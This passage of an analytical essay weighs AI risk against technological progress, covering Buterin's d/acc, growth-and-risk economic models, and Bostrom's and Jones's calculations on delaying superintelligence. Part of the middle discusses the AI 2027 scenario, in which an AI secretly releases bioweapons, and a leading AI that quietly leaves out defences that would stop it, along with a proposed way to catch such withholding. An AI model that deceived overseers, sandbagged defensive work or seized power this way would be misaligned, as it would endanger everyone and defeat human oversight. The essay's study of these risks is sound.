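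Buterin's version, d/acc, is more political. Its name is a reply to e/acc, the effective accelerationism movement. He shares much of the movement's impatience, for instance with the time American regulators take to approve drugs. But he takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and he distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use that power wisely. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin thinks these belong together, because people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a system in which local governments and referendums decide a great deal.

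Households and companies can install air filters or secure software without putting anyone in charge of the world, which partly answers Toner's complaint that safety advocates are drawn to control.

Critics told Buterin that his plan was too slow. They said that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, building good technology would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow down the bad technology. In his 2025 follow-up, he called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. One of the two remedies he proposed was legal liability, which he would extend even to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacked, to give them a reason to secure it.

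The other measure, for use if liability proved too weak, was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could shut down civilian machines while letting an army's machines run.

Crawford wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress) for people who love technology and are tired of hearing about its dangers. He asks them to treat safety as one of the things that progress achieves. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation damage. People solved such problems only after the injuries, but in the twentieth century they began to test more products before selling them. Crawford welcomes that change, although he thinks concern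 for safety has also stunted nuclear power and delayed medicines.

He calls his attitude "solutionism". A solutionist looks for dangers early and tries to solve them, while a complacent optimist dismisses them and a defeatist treats them as a reason to stop. He also makes the tactical argument that the public is already worried, so if technologists offer no plan that lets AI development continue, politicians will adopt somebody else's. His examples of AI accidents involve software faults in things like power plants and cargo ships. Engineers can learn from a first accident of that kind, but not from one that kills everybody.

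### What people have built

The projects under these names are mostly small. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for open-source work on detecting, preventing and treating airborne diseases. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First created a programme called def/acc. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, but said the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary. Six months later he pointed to IRIS, which aims to make computer hardware easier to verify, and to a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours. In 2026 he was also talking about "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom, according to *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*.

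Some of the most ambitious ideas are still proposals. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that would detect a pathogen and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. Cryptographers are working on ways to screen encrypted DNA orders so that customers would not have to reveal secret designs.

Counting only projects that call themselves d/acc would miss a lot of relevant work, since most vaccine researchers have never used the label. Fire safety gives a better sense of what full protection can cost. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion on it in 2014. He thinks nobody yet has a convincing programme for the dangers of superintelligence, although many people are working on parts of one.

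### Telling protection from danger

Steering technology requires knowing which inventions will protect people. Crawford told Asterisk that this is possible in some cases but hard, and that he hears far more praise for steering in the abstract than analysis of what to do in a given field. Bostrom's original paper illustrates the difficulty. In 2002 he recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, but many who now use his framework consider superintelligence the greatest danger and would put it last.

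Nielsen raises a more fundamental objection, that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is useful for both good and harm. To make a viral therapy safe, researchers must learn what controls how a virus spreads and evades the immune system. A weapon designer could use the same knowledge to make a virus more dangerous.

Buterin replies that a principle can be useful even when some cases are unclear. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom, for example, but few conclude that freedom is a useless idea. Sandbrink and colleagues' point about late steering also helps, because funders can wait until a technology's effects are visible.

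These replies work best for technologies close to everyday use. An air filter, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to make a virus. Nielsen himself favours this kind of protection, and notes that society manages fire with building materials, alarms and fire codes rather than by trying to invent a harmless match. The replies work less well for general-purpose AI, which can find software flaws for a defender or an attacker. Even alignment research can make AI products better and so speed up their adoption. Steering is therefore more reliable for filters, sensors and vaccines than for AI, the technology that worries safety advocates most.

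### Does steering turn into slowing?

Crawford also warned in 2024 that, without detailed plans, a wish to steer technology "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". He thought this was already happening with AI. Collier replied that Bostrom had proposed steering because he thought bans would fail, and that the idea is at least as much about what to build as about what to restrict. She pointed to Esvelt's projects, which include security for DNA synthesis machines and stations for detecting viruses in wastewater. Very little of that work involves regulation.

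The history of the idea partly supports Crawford. Bostrom's definition included slowing dangerous technologies from the start. In 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that delaying such technologies might be beneficial. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), their peer-reviewed version under a new name, uses the words "delay or halt". Buterin had no particular plan for slowing AI in 2023, but a little over a year later he described a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI chips.

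But none of them wants technology in general to slow down. Buterin argues that delaying growth does enormous harm, and that outside a totalitarian world whoever cheats on a general slowdown will get ahead. His switch would affect industrial AI hardware for a year or two, and he would use it only if there were signs of approaching catastrophe.

One way to tell steering from a general call to stop is to ask what the delay is for. Bostrom's limits on nanotechnology would have ended once reliable defences were in place. Holding back virus-design models until DNA companies screen their orders is steering in the same sense. There may be good reasons to hold these models back indefinitely, but that proposal needs a different argument.

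### Threats that may have no defence

Steering technology towards defence doesn't help if no defence is possible. Nielsen fears that science will lead to "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple versions of Bostrom's black balls. He expects superintelligence to find new threats much faster than people have, while defences often depend on institutions, which change slowly.

A misaligned superintelligence would be an especially hard case because it could work against the defenders. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them.

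Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI could cover the plains with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could put filters and sensors in buildings. He also expects good tools for finding software flaws to favour defenders in the end, because developers could use them before releasing their programs. Defences that gave an attack a high chance of partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. But he admitted that the defences would not work if the AI controlled every country's security forces, could hack all their defences at once, or persuaded people that they needed no defence.

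Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the second-strongest AI might also be misaligned, or might not exist. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal until it is too late. The leading company's AI could fund an impressive range of defensive projects while leaving out those that would stop it. He thought even a six-month lead might be decisive. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time, since nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

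Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful. He pointed out that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a rival six months behind might still have time to help. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what such an omission meant, because an AI could have innocent reasons for different priorities.

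The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Kokotajlo agreed that more time would leave more room for defences, and that people should not assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. Buterin's case depends on at least one capable AI being on the defenders' side, so steering cannot replace alignment. Besides building defences, he would use a treaty on the most advanced hardware to delay superintelligence, which he thinks would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty.

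## Does faster growth raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Buterin wants superintelligence to arrive later, but he also thinks that slowing growth in general does enormous harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower technological progress usually isn't safer, even if new technologies keep bringing new dangers. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk of catastrophe is "typically positive and may easily be high". Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm.

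If they are right, people who tried to slow all technology for the sake of safety would damage both progress and safety.

### The hazard rate and the total risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that people cause an existential catastrophe, given that they have not caused one yet. The cumulative risk, R, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, or the area under its graph over time. In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the chance of survival as e⁻ᴿ, so the total risk, or the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, is 1 − e⁻ᴿ.

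Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology that lasts 200 years, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. R is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, which makes the total risk about 18%, slightly less than 20% because a civilisation can be destroyed only once. If humanity gets through the same stage in 100 years at the same yearly hazard, R is 0.1 and the total risk is about 9.5%.

If humanity stops at that stage for good, the hazard never ends, and the cumulative risk reaches 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining the world returned to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. If they repeated that century enough times, one of those stand-offs would presumably end in catastrophe.

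So long-term survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough for R to be finite. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is, so a temporary burst of progress cannot make one more likely. If it does, moving faster through the dangerous years lowers the total risk, even though people living through them may see the yearly hazard rise and conclude that progress is making the world less safe.

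If catastrophe is eventually certain, however, faster progress can make it come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a primitive society with a tiny hazard rate might survive for a very long time, while a fast-growing one could soon reach a permanently higher hazard rate. Anyone who cares how many people live before the catastrophe would count that as a loss.

### Old dangers and new inventions

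Halving the length of the dangerous stage halved R because the yearly hazard stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from technology that already exists. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are dangerous every year until people get rid of them or find better ways to prevent their use. Transition risk comes from developing something new. In slides for a January 2025 talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave as examples a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

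Aschenbrenner shared an early draft in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), and a commenter compared the problem to walking or running in the rain. Someone who runs home gets less wet because they spend less time outside. State risk works the same way, since it builds up with time spent in a dangerous state. The commenter then imagined raindrops hanging motionless in the air. A runner would hit as many of them as a walker, only sooner. If each invention carries a fixed danger, faster progress brings the same total risk sooner.

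In the 200-year example, doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 100 years. If it also doubles the yearly hazard, to 0.2%, R is again 0.2 and the total risk is again 18%. More generally, if society moves s times as fast, the stage takes 200/s years. If the yearly hazard is then 0.1% × sᶻ, the cumulative risk R is 0.2 × sᶻ⁻¹. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk when z is below 1, leaves it unchanged when z is 1, and raises it when z is above 1.

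| Effect of doubling the speed on the yearly hazard | New yearly hazard | Length of the stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (z = 0) | 0.1% | 100 years | 9.5% |
| Rises by about 40% (z = 0.5) | 0.14% | 100 years | 13% |
| Doubles (z = 1) | 0.2% | 100 years | 18% |
| Quadruples (z = 2) | 0.4% | 100 years | 33% |

The economist Charles Jones assumed z = 1 in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is like another pull of the trigger. A value above 1 would mean inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together than when they come one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before the next appears.

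In reality, both existing technology and new inventions contribute to the hazard. Suppose that existing technology causes 0.08% of the 0.1% a year and new inventions cause 0.02%, and that the hazard from new inventions quadruples whenever progress doubles in speed. The safest speed is then twice today's, with a total risk of about 15%. At four times today's speed, the total risk returns to 18%. But if new inventions cause 0.08% and existing technology only 0.02%, the safest speed is half of today's, and the total risk is again about 15%.

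These numbers are invented, but they show how to read Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion. In a passage of their 2025 paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that transition risk can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. A positive growth rate can still be lower than the present one, so this doesn't support the reading of 2PM, a business publication, which took the paper to show that risk has to be "outrun" and that caution should never take the form of braking.

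Trammell thinks existing technology causes most of today's hazard. In the forum discussion, he supposed a hazard of 1% per century and guessed that halting growth would reduce it only to about 0.8%, because nuclear stockpiles and climate instability would remain. He was correcting a commenter who had started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 20% chance of catastrophe this century. Trammell noted that most of that figure reflects technologies Ord expects later in the century.

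But if the worst dangers lie ahead, stopping before them may look attractive. In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter with AI in mind argued that stagnation might be better if humanity is still at the foot of a very high peak of risk. Suppose the hazard today is 0.01% a year, which is Trammell's 1% per century, and crossing the peak means 50 years at 1% a year. Crossing then carries a 39% risk. Staying put for 1,000 years carries a 9.5% risk, and would become as dangerous as crossing only after about 5,000 years. The objection is therefore strong for anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. But someone who expects humanity to cross the peak eventually gains nothing from waiting unless people use the time to make the crossing safer.

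### Why richer societies might be safer

So far nothing explains why the hazard rate would fall. The paper's explanation is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. The hazard rate would then follow an upside-down U, rising while societies are poor enough to prefer consumption and falling once they are rich enough to pay for protection. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

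The 2024 version uses two equations for this. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and let x be the share of A that they do consume. Consumption is C = A × x. The hazard rate is h = k × Aᵃ × xᵇ, where k is a constant, a measures how much more dangerous technology gets as it advances, and b measures how well giving up consumption reduces the danger.

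In the authors' simulation, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If they hold consumption constant and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. The hazard falls only because b is larger than a. If b were smaller than a, people could reduce the hazard only by consuming less and less, and the authors regard a fall to zero consumption as another way of destroying civilisation.

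Whether people will choose to pay for safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When γ is above 1, the value falls faster, so a growing society shifts so much spending to safety that the hazard rate falls exponentially, and humanity may survive indefinitely. When γ is 1 or below, the hazard rate falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The paper uses 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

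Their simulation starts in 1949, when a war between nuclear superpowers first became possible, and assumes growth of 2% a year. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks at nearly 0.2% around 2049 and then declines, but that date is not a forecast, because they picked some of the numbers to make the graph clear. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

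Expected growth affects safety spending today. People who expect a better future have more to lose from a catastrophe, so an ideal planner would impose stricter rules now.

Aschenbrenner's solo paper *Existential risk and growth* (2020) already centred on the Kuznets curve, but the model has since changed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in the 2020 model, society could direct inventors towards either ordinary technology or safety technology. Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a bigger economy added greatly to the danger and research soon brought diminishing returns. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says that later versions replaced safety goods with the share of output that society gives up. By 2024 the model also included transition risk, and its main claim was limited to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which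 speeds up all technology together. The 2025 abstract treats technological solutions as a separate benefit of growth, alongside the Kuznets curve, and criticises earlier models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

Adding safety spending also changes the condition for transition risk. Faster invention creates more danger at once, which gives the planner a stronger reason to pay for protection. Once that spending has begun, a brief speed-up lowers the total risk as long as z is below 1 + b/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values, this limit rises from 1 to 5. But the authors warn that the formula sets the limit too high, because it assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. That is true of testing wastewater for new viruses, but not of protective equipment, since each laboratory needs its own.

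### Shulman's objection

A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion quoted the existential risk researcher Carl Shulman, who objected that the early model treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. In his view, this assumes away nearly all of the problem.

Shulman applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A planner acting for all of humanity would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons, so there would be no arsenals. The planner would also have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19 at the start, and would spend far more on renewable energy and AI safety research. Real governments do none of this because even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people at risk, and its politicians care more about their own terms of office. Getting richer does not solve the problem, because a country that fears conquest may build dangerous technology at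 any level of wealth.

Part of the objection is less damaging than it looks. If governments gave a catastrophe only a tenth of the weight it deserves, the model's equations, with the simulation's values, imply that the hazard rate would eventually be about six times as high as under an ideal planner but would still fall at the same pace. The Kuznets curve would be higher and later, but it would still exist.

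Rivalry is a more serious problem because it gives people a reason to create danger, and that reason may not weaken as they grow richer. Rivalry can affect companies in the same way as countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even when they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off.

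Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but reply that a slowdown would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman's later work with Elliott Thornley, which argues that governments do far too little about existential risk. On its estimates, spending $400 billion over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would cost an estimated 0.06% of world consumption. If governments are ignoring such a cheap way to reduce risk, they are far from the ideal planner.

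Getting through a dangerous stage faster can reduce risk even without a planner, but only if the next stage is safer. The main reason to expect a safer stage was that richer societies would spend more wisely. Without such spending, the case for growth depends on technological solutions such as vaccines, which people may invent and buy for ordinary reasons even if no government plans for the risk of extinction.

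### Speeding up everything and speeding up AI

The result is a good argument against slowing technology as a whole, but it doesn't support accelerating AI by itself. The authors say that their first model has no implications for speeding up some technologies without the rest. They think that helping vaccine research while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change in overall speed. This approach, called differential technological development, is consistent with their theory.

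They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose protective policies and tools improve at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology, and after t years they have divided the hazard by (1 + t)². The hazard starts at 0.1% a year and, without this protection, would grow in proportion to technology. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total risk over all time is only 0.2%. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that catastrophe is certain.

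Frontier AI could resemble this example. Companies can buy more chips to speed up training, but treaties and safety institutions may take as long as they always have. It is less clear whether alignment research would lag, since AI could speed that up too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the risk under different assumptions about how productive safety research is, how much of it carries over to stronger models, and how much it also increases capability. Nobody yet knows which of those assumptions are right.

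For a single risky technology, economists can reach a very different conclusion about speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that nobody can undo once a company has scaled it up. People learn about its dangers partly by using it and partly by waiting. The company may care too little about harm to others, or stand to gain far more than others do. The best protection against the worst case is for a regulator to cap how far the company can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Waiting can also leave time for safety research, and the model allows for harm that is harder to repair at larger scales. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not recommend stopping, because delay postpones the benefits and some lessons come only from use.

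The Kuznets curve gives little reassurance about misaligned AI in particular. *The Economics of p(doom)* applies it to an economy where humans are still in charge. People who are growing richer can respond to pollution or to a rising risk of pandemics, but after an AI takeover they would have no later chance to spend more on safety. In the simulation, wealth also takes centuries to make the world safe, while the people most worried about AI expect the danger within years or decades.

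An accelerationist can reply that if AI speeds up research in every field, accelerating it comes close to accelerating everything, and delaying it also delays vaccines and other defences. This is a serious argument, and the hazard rate gives a rough idea of how much it matters. If dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, ten more years of exposure to them would add about one percentage point to the total risk. At Trammell's 1% per century, those ten years would add about a tenth of a point. Both figures assume that, without the delay, AI would remove those dangers at once, and that the delay would hold back all its benefits.

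A pause limited to frontier models would probably have a smaller downside than that. Semafor's *View*, a July 2026 column on a proposal by Kokotajlo's group for a temporary pause, argued that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. On these figures, a ten-year delay that cut the risk from AI itself by more than about one percentage point would make humanity safer overall, whatever people lost in the meantime.

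## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth?

But if AI would one day cure most diseases, everyone who dies during a delay loses the chance to be cured. Anyone who supports a delay has to decide how large a reduction in risk would justify this loss, and two people who agree on every fact about AI can answer differently because they value different things. Nick Bostrom has worked out an answer twice, 23 years apart, from opposite starting points.

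### If all future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should think about slow technological progress. A civilisation that spread to other galaxies could support vastly more people than Earth can, so every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction wastes all of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

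If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, an extra 1% chance of reaching that future is worth 10 million years on average. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

This depends on treating people who may never exist as if their lives mattered as much as anyone's. Many philosophers reject that. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a child who is never born loses nothing.

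### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps a few months to live, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it works it brings many years of better health. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades. Andreessen makes a cruder form of the same argument when he complains that slowing AI causes deaths.

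In the simplest version, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and the average person has about 1,400 years left. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the risk would have to be below about 33%.

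A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and society can wait for better alignment research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and looks for the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. His formula is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t is the best delay in years and p is the risk of launching today. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (2.5%, or one in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (about 0.07%). The rate of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. If t comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these delays:

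| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies waiting until it reaches about 19%. Another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during that year would cancel out the gain. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching is better in Bostrom's model even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

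Other assumptions change the delays without changing the general pattern. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before it, the best delay in the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. Bostrom also takes into account that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, which makes the delays somewhat longer.

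Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed version, in which the speed of safety work varies. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A pause would therefore achieve the most when a company has built the system but not yet deployed it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to pause for months or perhaps a few years.

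But somebody has to be able to stop at that moment. Bostrom thinks the leading company could use its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, but he notes that such leads are currently a few months at most. Rivalry would also be most intense at the point when he advises waiting.

The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. New medicine could change the best date for everyone. Bostrom says that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

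He leaves out future generations, along with questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status. He also treats timing as if someone could choose a date. Real pauses might start too early, drive research into secret military programmes or become permanent, so he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

In this paper, Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone but still advises getting to AGI quickly. Like his 2002 paper, it counts against the claim that people who fear extinction must oppose progress.

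### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he is dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In 2013 Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives, whereas this paper leaves out future people. Häggström acknowledges that Bostrom is open about this, but thinks the disclaimer lets him avoid responsibility for conclusions that politicians might take literally.

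Häggström also objects that the calculation considers how much good life living people would get instead of what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might hurry for their parents' sake. But the calculation gives no weight to a living person's concern for generations not yet born. Häggström suspects that if anyone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%.

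His third objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives. Häggström thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

Bostrom has answered similar criticism from other readers. He wrote that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what follows from each part separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is true, but governments also plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and people can care much less about the future than the present without being indifferent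 to extinction.

Even modest concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the acceptable delay in Bostrom's model would then be nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

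Calculating life expectancy cannot resolve the objection about consent. But the objection also applies to a ban, which would be imposed on dying patients who would gladly take the risk.

### A break-even case

A simpler example helps show where people disagree. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. Suppose AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths and give everyone a very long life, but might kill everyone when it arrives. How much would a year's delay have to reduce that risk to be worth it?

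A utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing regards the death of 10% of people as just as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, made this comparison in its summary of a talk by the economist Charles Jones. About 0.75% of people die each year, so if only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by roughly 7.5 points.

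The required reduction in risk is smaller if AI is less useful. If AI could prevent only half of the deaths, the break-even point would be about half as high. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the break-even point would be about 0.25 points. Someone who died during the delay would lose those 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 in an extinction, including the 40 they could already expect.

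Counting future people lowers it much further. People born later would get the cure whether it arrived this year or next, so a delay costs them almost nothing, while extinction would mean that they never lived. Suppose births continue at about 130 million a year, near the present rate, and each future life counts as much as a present one:

| Who counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
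|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.75 percentage points |
| Also everyone born in the next 100 years | 0.29 points |
| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 0.045 points |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | 0.00005 points |

*Astronomical Waste* implies a break-even reduction in risk of a ten-millionth of a percentage point. A person can favour a delay without accepting a figure nearly that low. If everyone born in the next 1,000 years counts a tenth as much as a living person, the break-even reduction is about 0.29 points, the same as if everyone born in the next century counts fully.

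Bostrom's formula also overstates how many people will die in the next few years. He used a yearly death rate of 2.5% because a constant rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years, but most deaths come in old age, and the current rate is only 0.75%. Using that rate, the best delay in the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but over a decade it will stay much closer to 0.75% than to 2.5%. So even someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably want a long delay, provided safety work reduces the risk that fast.

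### Richer lives and longer lives

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using AI carries a small risk of extinction. Society can turn AI off at any time and keep the wealth it has gained.

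Jones shows that society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Standard American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption per person. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio is 10, so society should start using AI and stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already less than six, so society should never start.

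How long society should continue depends on γ, which, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For a 1% yearly risk, Jones finds:

| γ | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, more wealth can always make life better by a worthwhile amount. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise, so people who already live well have little to gain by gambling. Jones's yearly risks are invented, but the table shows why an entrepreneur and a cautious saver could want opposite policies given the same forecast of growth and extinction. It also suggests that people in poor countries might accept more risk than people in rich ones, because extra consumption would improve their lives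 more.

Longer life is an exception because it doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption, and Jones notes that it is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. Even with γ at 3, he would accept a risk of about 25% if AI cut death rates in half. He and Bostrom therefore agree that the best argument for taking large risks with AI is that it could prevent deaths, and that the prospect of greater wealth is a much weaker one.

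*The Economics of p(doom)* gives far stricter limits for wealth alone. It compares an economy growing at 1.75% a year with one that grows at 30% after an AI takeover, unless the AI kills everyone at once. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45% when γ is 1, about 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

The last two figures depend heavily on how good we assume life already is. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life has no value in the model. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's value in the same equations raises the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 8%. That is still far below 45%, so γ matters a great deal, but the paper's smallest thresholds are not a reliable guide to how cautious a society should be.

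The paper also raises the question of whose γ should count. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision for everyone, and the paper suggests they may be unusually willing to take risks.

### Money instead of time

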